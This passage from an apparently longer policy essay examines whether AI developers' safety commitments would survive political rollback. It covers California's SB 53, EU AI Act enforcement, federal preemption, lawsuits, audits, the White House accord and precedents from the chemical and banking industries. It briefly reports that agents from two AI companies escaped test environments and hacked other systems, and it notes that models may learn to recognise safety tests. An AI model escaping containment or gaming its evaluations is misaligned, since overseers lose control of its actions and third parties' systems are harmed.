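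*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies disclose how they manage risks, and the state checks their claims. The checking is less developed than the disclosure, and the report says California will need to strengthen it.

Illinois's audits could help. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the governor's signature, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material departure from the law. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses its auditor, whereas the banks in Agarwal and colleagues' study could not choose their examiners.

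### Larger fines from Europe

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the act.

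The European Commission had no power to enforce these duties for the first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to fix problems and have a model taken off the market, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

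The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to 3% of that, or €600 million. Suppose dropping a misuse filter would save the company €10 million a year. A 2% chance of the full fine would be enough to make it keep the filter, since the expected penalty would be €12 million. A single $1 million fine in California would not be enough even if it were certain. California could fine the company for several violations, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fine, but as written, EU law is clearly the stronger deterrent.

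The Commission has few people to enforce the AI Act. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. European politics can also shift. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, though not those for general-purpose models.

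Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents from both companies escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the largest fines available would not apply to some of the most alarming incidents so far.

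European law also helps preserve some safeguards outside Europe more than others. Carmakers prefer to build one car for the whole American market, so California's standards influence what people in other states can buy. AI developers can more easily treat one market differently, for example by giving Europeans a different filter or releasing a model there later. But they can't test a model or guard its weights for Europe alone, so other countries also benefit from those safeguards.

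### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major developer to do so. Anthropic said the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, would meet its legal duties, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be.

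On 28 May 2026, OpenAI similarly separated what the law requires from its wider safety practices. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws, and serves as both the company's framework under California law and the public summary that the EU code calls for. OpenAI (2026) announced that its Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

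These documents are the clearest change in developers' conduct that state and EU law has produced, and in two places they cover dangers that the voluntary policies had dropped. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a danger to test for before release. Its legal document from a year later lists harmful manipulation as one of four categories of risk, presumably because EU law requires developers to address it. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand, so the law seems to have done more to return the subject to OpenAI's documents than to restore testing before release. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy in February 2026.

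After a repeal, commitments that appear only in the legal document would be most at risk, because a company could drop them without breaking any voluntary promise. If California repealed SB 53, OpenAI would still need nearly the same document for the EU. If a federal law and the EU both relaxed the rules, OpenAI would have little reason beyond its own judgment and outside pressure to keep manipulation on the list.

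The two-document system may also weaken the law while it is in force. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and both companies have named the narrower document as that framework. A court might count the voluntary policies too, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough to include them. The law also bars developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. But a company's lawyers still have a reason to put ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them is less likely to bring a fine.

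Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 ensured developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later, the company openly dropped its promise to pause. That promise was in its voluntary policy, but SB 53 would have allowed the same change in the policy the law requires.

### Attempts to override state laws

Opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them through Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Trump's executive order that December instead threatened states with lawsuits and loss of funding, because a president can't cancel a state law by order.

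The threats had some effect, even though the administration had apparently not carried out any of them by mid-June 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican support, and its sponsor told reporters that "we're pretty independent," according to ABC News. Legislatures, like companies, can evidently give way to an expected rollback, so states are a less reliable backstop than one would expect from their laws.

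The House draft of June 2026 would have gone further by suspending state laws on AI development for three years, but its sponsors did not see it as deregulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Representative Trahan's office that describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized." Developers would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

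Anthropic wanted a federal law too. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a license. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

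Supporters of a single national rule argue that a model sold everywhere shouldn't have to satisfy dozens of legislatures. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that federal law should replace state rules because a patchwork of them is costly, confusing and self-defeating. From January 2027, a developer that discovers a serious incident will face different deadlines in California and New York. A national rule would also cover developers that could otherwise avoid the states with strict laws.

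So far, the patchwork of state laws looks manageable, since New York and Illinois largely copied California. KPMG suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice. Londono's argument would be stronger if other states passed laws that conflicted with these. By contrast, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the House draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling and leave states unable to respond to new harms.

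A safeguard's survival depends most on who could still enforce the rule if a president lost interest in it. If only federal officials can enforce a national rule, nobody else can step in when they stop. The House draft partly solved this problem by giving state attorneys general a role. A federal minimum that leaves stronger state laws in place, as in the three proposals before Congress in December, solves it more fully but gives companies less uniform rules.

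State AI laws are also harder for Congress to override than California's car emissions standards. California needs federal permission to set those standards, and the Senate voted 51 to 44 to cancel it under a procedure that requires only a simple majority. SB 53 needs no federal permission, and an ordinary bill to override it would usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

Even if a federal AI law did not mention state laws, a court could decide that it conflicted with them and overrode them. California, New York and Illinois have tried to prevent this. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that their laws let a developer satisfy some state duties by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal standard, if the state approves that standard. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, while Illinois also allows it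 for frameworks and audits. These provisions reduce the potential for conflict, which gives a court less reason to strike down the state laws.

### Courts and the Federal Trade Commission

Lawsuits have already changed how AI companies treat minors. In August 2025, the parents of a California teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. About a week later, the company announced parental controls, which it introduced in September. Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters and faced similar lawsuits, barred people under 18 from open-ended chats in November. Both companies also faced pressure from regulators, journalists and a California bill, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason for these changes.

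In these cases, the families knew who had been harmed and had records of the conversations, and the company could afford to compensate each family. A lawsuit over a weakened biological-weapons filter might lack these features. Lawsuits can also cost companies far more than state fines. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, which is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But people usually can't sue until someone has been harmed, and Friedman's objection still applies to a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

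Nonprofits including Public Citizen have asked a court to act before harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' own warnings about the technology. A judge would have to accept a very broad reading of consumer law to order such a halt. Outsiders could still learn a good deal about which safeguards the companies have kept from a narrower outcome, such as an order to hand over internal safety records.

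The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already demand such records. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reports that Anthropic warned the investigation could change how it designs its models (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

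The FTC's power over deceptive practices can turn a voluntary promise into something close to a legal duty. A company that advertises a safeguard it has secretly dropped may be deceiving its customers, even if no law required the safeguard. As with SB 53, the company can respond by promising less. The FTC is also a federal agency whose commissioners are appointed by the president, so it can't be relied on to make up for a rollback that comes from the White House.

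### Insurers and customers

An insurer could reward a safeguard with a lower premium. Suppose a developer has $300 million of cover, and a misuse filter reduces the chance of a claim for the full amount from 4% to 2% a year. The filter would save the insurer an average of $6 million a year, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to that amount. If the filter costs $10 million a year, the full discount would cover more than half of that, regardless of federal regulation.

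The figures for the filter are invented, and insurers don't yet have the records to calculate real ones. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims related to AI. An exclusion leaves more of the risk with companies that use AI, which might make them choose suppliers more carefully, but it gives the developer no discount for a better filter. Insurance might still fill some of the gap left by regulation, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed a frontier developer's safeguards.

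Customers have more influence over the safeguards that protect them. OpenAI lists security certifications and outside security reviews of the kind large businesses often ask suppliers for. A developer that let these lapse would lose contracts, so they would probably continue even if every law on frontier AI were repealed. Business customers have less reason to ask how well a model refuses to help other users build weapons.

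The largest customers can also press developers to weaken safeguards. In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The order punished the company for keeping its restrictions, whereas California had used its purchases in 2019 to support stricter car standards. V can be negative for a safeguard like Anthropic's, because the company loses a customer by keeping it.

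### What would settle the matter

If a court or Congress blocked SB 53, researchers could compare the commitments that only California requires with those the EU also requires. If developers dropped only the commitments unique to California, the EU would be acting as a backstop. If they kept both kinds, the more likely explanations would be customers, courts or the developers' own convictions. Researchers would need to examine companies' practices as well as their documents.

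Researchers could get some evidence of the state laws' effect without waiting for a repeal, by comparing models trained with slightly more than the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations with models trained with slightly less. If a developer tests both equally thoroughly, the laws are probably not why it tests. But a developer might deliberately stay below the threshold, so researchers would also need to check whether models cluster just under it.

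California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due in January 2027, but it will be anonymous and combine the reports, so readers may learn little about any one company. Illinois's audits should be more informative when they begin in 2028. If an auditor found that a developer had kept its framework but stopped following it, outsiders would have a kind of evidence they have lacked. The attorney general would then have to test whether the law could make the company follow its framework again.

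## Which forms of commitment are hard to abandon

A commitment is hard to abandon if the company would lose something by leaving it, whoever wins the next election. In the starting case of the earlier table, a company that puts the chance of a rule at 30% is $7 million better off if it drops the safeguard (40 − 15 − 0.3 × 60). Suppose it has signed a contract that requires it to pay $50 million if it drops the safeguard. The contract changes the decision only if the company thinks the chance of having to pay is above 14% (7/50). If the chance of a rule falls to zero, dropping the safeguard is worth $25 million before any contract payment, and the company keeps the safeguard only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is above 50% (25/50).

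That chance depends on whether anyone would find out, and on whether the people entitled to a penalty would insist on it.

### A promise that no one checked

The American chemical industry has long experience with promises that companies can break with little consequence. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public who viewed the industry favorably fell from 30% to 14%. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989, the industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a mandatory program for its members, who accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

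The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a program to save office paper could have counted as waste reduction. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one. A member of its board described the approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it.

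Such a program could still work, because executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers at meetings and companies could learn from one another how to pollute less. But a company could also join to improve its reputation and do nothing. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible smoke screen, because it makes careless and careful companies look alike. After an accident, a careless member could even cite the program as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

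To find out which effect was stronger, the researchers compared members with other chemical companies in a sample of about 1,500, allowing for plant size and products. Members reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Later research was also unfavorable to the program. In some comparisons, members' plants increased their toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to output, by 7–9% compared with similar plants, while the average plant was reducing its own by about 6% a year.

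Companies chose whether to join the association, so these comparisons don't prove that Responsible Care made anyone pollute more, but they do make it hard to believe that the program achieved much. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, points out that Responsible Care companies have a worker safety rate five times better than US manufacturing as a whole. Manufacturing includes foundries and sawmills, so a comparison with chemical companies outside the program would be more informative. The association later began to require outside certification, so the early results apply only to the original version of the program.

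Antitrust law was one reason for the lenient enforcement, since it limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. The nuclear power industry got around this problem by involving the government. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects its members' plants. King and Lenox note that the institute had twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

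### Inspections and explicit threats

The EPA's audit policy also encourages companies to police themselves by waiving or reducing penalties for those that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn which of those that had committed to regulating themselves went on to comply better with the law.

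Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat from a regulator, and significantly less likely if they had a history of violations. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky concludes that regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists" make companies keep such promises.

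A company that signs up to escape a particular threat may lose interest in its commitment once the threat has passed, while regular inspections continue to make neglect risky. But Short and Toffel did not assign threats at random. Regulators probably threaten companies they already distrust, and those companies might have broken their promises anyway, so the result on threats is less certain. The result on inspections is more credible because it agrees with the California experiment, in which randomly chosen workplaces became safer after an inspection.

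Inspections may also affect whether companies check themselves, though the evidence is mixed. *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, which used data on S&P 500 companies, found that facilities were more likely to carry out environmental audits if their parent company had been inspected before or faced larger liabilities for contaminated sites. Other researchers found no sign that inspections led companies to use the EPA's policy.

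Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement. If a government cuts inspections and relies on companies' promises instead, those promises may therefore weaken too. Short suggests that activists can partly make up for missing inspectors by providing "another set of eyeballs." But activists can monitor a chemical plant from outside more easily than an AI company, where most of what matters happens on private servers.

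### How a climate alliance of banks fell apart

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance failed when its members left, even though the public could see them leave. The United Nations Environment Programme convened the alliance in April 2021. Its members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions they finance to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. More than 140 banks eventually joined. The alliance couldn't fine them, and they were free to leave.

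In the United States, membership soon became a political liability. Republican attorneys general began investigating the largest American members in 2022, and Republicans in Congress argued that climate alliances might violate antitrust law. Some American banks threatened to leave that year. The wider coalition of financial companies that included the alliance then stopped requiring members to join Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that had taken a stricter position on fossil fuels.

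Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Trump won the election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America left by the end of the year, and Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase left in the first week of January. All six left before Trump took office, so they abandoned the commitment because of what they expected his government to do. Several large Canadian and Japanese banks followed in the next few months.

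In April 2025, the remaining members voted to loosen the rules so that they could align their lending with limiting global warming to well below 2°C, instead of the 1.5°C previously required. HSBC still left in July, followed by Barclays and UBS in August. The alliance suspended its activities later that month and closed in October after a vote of its members, leaving its guidance online for banks to use.

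Loosening the rules probably failed because American politicians objected to membership itself, whatever the temperature target. Each departure also made the next one easier, since a bank that follows its competitors out runs less risk of headlines about abandoning the climate than the first to leave, and any bank that stays attracts more attention from hostile officials.

The banks may have given up less than it seemed. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez found in *Business as Usual* (2024) that European lenders with climate commitments had changed their lending no differently from lenders without them. Many banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets, although Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 target for financed emissions within about two months. When a commitment requires little, a company can keep it easily but will also lose few customers by abandoning it.

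### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new name for AI. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made pledges at the White House in 2023, were not among them. The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have

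1. internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release,
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes any problems,
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls, and
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

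Banks organize their risk controls in much the same way. Silicon Valley Bank had internal auditors, an external auditor and a board risk committee when it failed, so having the right controls doesn't guarantee that any of them works.

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it created no new legal requirements. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

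The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

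Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the minimum standards, which it writes itself. The auditor could help improve those standards, but might also end up certifying that the company meets undemanding ones. None of the deadlines requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings, which go to a board committee that answers to the company's shareholders.

Supporters see the accord as a quick first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Londono thinks the accord is a step toward a standard for self-regulation. Supporters can also fairly question whether there was an alternative that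 autumn. House Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that technological change had made an earlier House report's ideas for AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive." An auditor who starts work in January could find problems long before a law takes effect.

Critics doubt that the companies will do much without a legal penalty. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Others worry about secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" when the White House declined in August to release a framework for evaluating models, according to Fortune (2026). He wasn't writing about the accord, but its audits could attract the same objection. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), one auditor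 wants rules for auditors, so that those who do the work properly don't lose business to those who don't.

Responsible Care is a discouraging precedent because it too relied on standards that companies set for themselves. The accord improves on Responsible Care by requiring an outside auditor from the start. It also has only six signers, while the chemical association had about 180 members, so a signer that did nothing would be easier for the others to notice.

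The government also had more influence over these companies than the accord's wording suggests. Fortune reports that in June it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available. A developer might keep its promises to avoid similar treatment, but a president who can threaten a company informally can also stop doing so without telling anyone. The current administration sponsors the AI accord, whereas the banks left their alliance because the incoming administration disliked it. That sponsorship protects the accord only as long as the White House remains interested. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force behind the deadlines began a 120-day term in mid-October, which would end about two weeks after the second deadline.

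### Comparing the devices

A company can make its safety commitments more durable in several ways. The table shows, for each one, who could hold the company to its commitment and who could release it.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can waive it | Has it been tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing every change to a commitment | No one, unless a law requires the list | The company | Partly, because Anthropic marks the changes in most of its revisions |
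| Outside audit | The board, or a state attorney general where a law requires the audit | The company, if the audit is voluntary | Not yet under the accord or Illinois law |
| Contract | The other party, in court | The other party | Yes, by truck makers that sued to escape one |
| Board or trust with special powers | Directors or trustees | Directors, or a large majority of shareholders | Yes, at OpenAI in 2023 |
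| Protection for staff who speak out | The employee, in court | No one at the company, where a law grants it | Only slightly |
| Commitment conditional on rivals | Usually no one | The company, if it judges whether the condition holds | No |

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California's justification requirement and the EU's code of practice are less demanding. A company can satisfy the EU code with a general description of how and why its framework changed. Listing more separate items seems to help readers, but making the account longer doesn't help them much.

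Publishing a marked-up copy with every edit would be a simple way to show readers what changed. Zhu traced one Anthropic revision that came with such a copy, and it showed all five material changes. Readers who saw only the written summaries would have been unaware, or only vaguely aware, of two of them. But Anthropic published a marked-up copy for only five of its seven revisions, and not for the largest. A company that can choose when to publish one may not do so for the revision that matters most. A marked-up copy also doesn't show which edits are important, so Zhu's list would be more useful.

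Publicly listing changes to safety commitments takes little effort and does not prevent the changes. It does make it harder for a developer to weaken its commitments unnoticed, which matters if customers or staff would object. The banks' climate alliance shows that openness achieves little when they don't object.

Unlike a list of changes, an outside audit can reveal that a company has stopped keeping a promise. An auditor allowed to take serious findings to a regulator, as the nuclear institute did, would be harder to ignore than one that reports only to the board. The company could still end a voluntary audit when the contract expires.

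Contracts are, in principle, the strongest of these forms of commitment, because someone outside the company can sue to enforce them and they remain in force if a legislature repeals a rule. But the other party has to care about the safeguard. A hospital would enforce a promise to protect its patients' records, but it might waive a promise about biological weapons in return for a lower price. A government or a nonprofit would be a better partner for promises that protect everyone.

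Choosing a good partner may not be enough to make a commitment hard to abandon. Four truck makers sued to get out of their agreement with California, even though it covered the situation that arose. Their lawsuit shows that contracts with a state may be vulnerable when the federal government changes its policy. It also shows that the agreement mattered, since the companies would have had little reason to sue if they could have ignored it.

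In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to overrule management, but couldn't use it against nearly the whole staff and the main investors.

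OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A safety committee kept the power to halt a model's release, and the two officials' involvement makes that arrangement harder to undo than an ordinary board policy. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Outsiders don't yet know how well either structure would protect safety if that meant giving up a great deal of revenue.

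**Staff who speak out.** In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

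The resignations probably helped bring about the September accord, though OpenAI's security incidents also contributed. Resignations are a limited way to enforce a commitment, because each employee can resign only once and the company then has one fewer person likely to object. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, nevertheless urged safety-minded staff in October to leave the leading developers (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). If many did, the companies would find it harder to hire, but there would be fewer witnesses inside.

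Protecting employees who stay may therefore be more useful. Internal complaints are not always enough. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. California's law lets employees take serious concerns to the authorities, forbids contracts that would stop them, and allows them to sue if the company retaliates. A company can't waive those rights, though a legislature could repeal them. Staff pressure can also work against safeguards, as it did when OpenAI's employees defeated the board in 2023, whether or not the board's decision was right.

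Clauses that let a company respond to a careless rival, like OpenAI's, make a commitment easier to abandon. But a condition about rivals can also make a commitment harder to abandon. For example, six developers could agree that a promise binds all of them once the sixth has signed. None would then have to go first or lose customers to a laxer rival in the group. Removing that pressure could matter more than a modest fine.

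No group of AI developers has tried this with a costly commitment. Someone would have to check that all the signers were complying, and the companies would need assurance that antitrust law allowed the arrangement. The accord's signers have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they already have a place to negotiate such a commitment. Developers outside the group could still undercut them.

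I expect that whichever of these devices an outsider can enforce will last longest after a change in politics. Listing changes and auditing mainly make a breach easier to detect, so they add most when a contract or law penalizes the breach. In the example at the start of this section, an auditor might raise the company's chance of having to pay the $50 million penalty from 5% to 30%. That would make the penalty large enough to deter a breach if the company still saw some chance of a rule, but not if it saw none.

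### Commitments that turn out to be wrong

A commitment that no one can change may preserve a mistake. A developer might bind itself to a test that later models learn to recognize, or to a filter that turns out to block doctors' questions and miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's defenders made a similar point when the company removed its promise to pause. Rigid rules could also discourage companies from promising anything.

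This is a good argument against permanent commitments, but a company can keep the ability to correct mistakes without being able to drop a safeguard overnight. It could promise to weaken a commitment only after 60 days' public notice and an outside reviewer's opinion, while strengthening commitments immediately. If a badly designed filter cost $1 million a week in lost sales, the notice period would cost roughly $9 million, which a company with billions in revenue could bear. If new models are only weeks apart, 60 days would usually be long enough to stop a company from loosening a commitment just to release its next model on time.

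If a safeguard was itself causing harm, the reviewer could let the company suspend it immediately, without waiting 60 days, and publish the reason afterward. The reviewer would need to be someone the company couldn't easily replace, or the emergency exception would soon become the normal way to change a commitment.

Companies can also commit firmly to results and stay flexible about methods, the reverse of what Responsible Care did. An AI developer could commit to a maximum rate at which independent testers get past its misuse filter, and let its engineers decide how to stay within it. This works less well for rare catastrophes, where a good result may only mean that no one has tried hard enough yet. For those, a developer may have to commit to things it can count, such as the number of people reviewing what the filter catches, and accept that it will sometimes need to revise the number.

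A notice period would have given critics, customers and staff two months to argue about Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. It would not have prevented the change, because the company was willing to make it openly.
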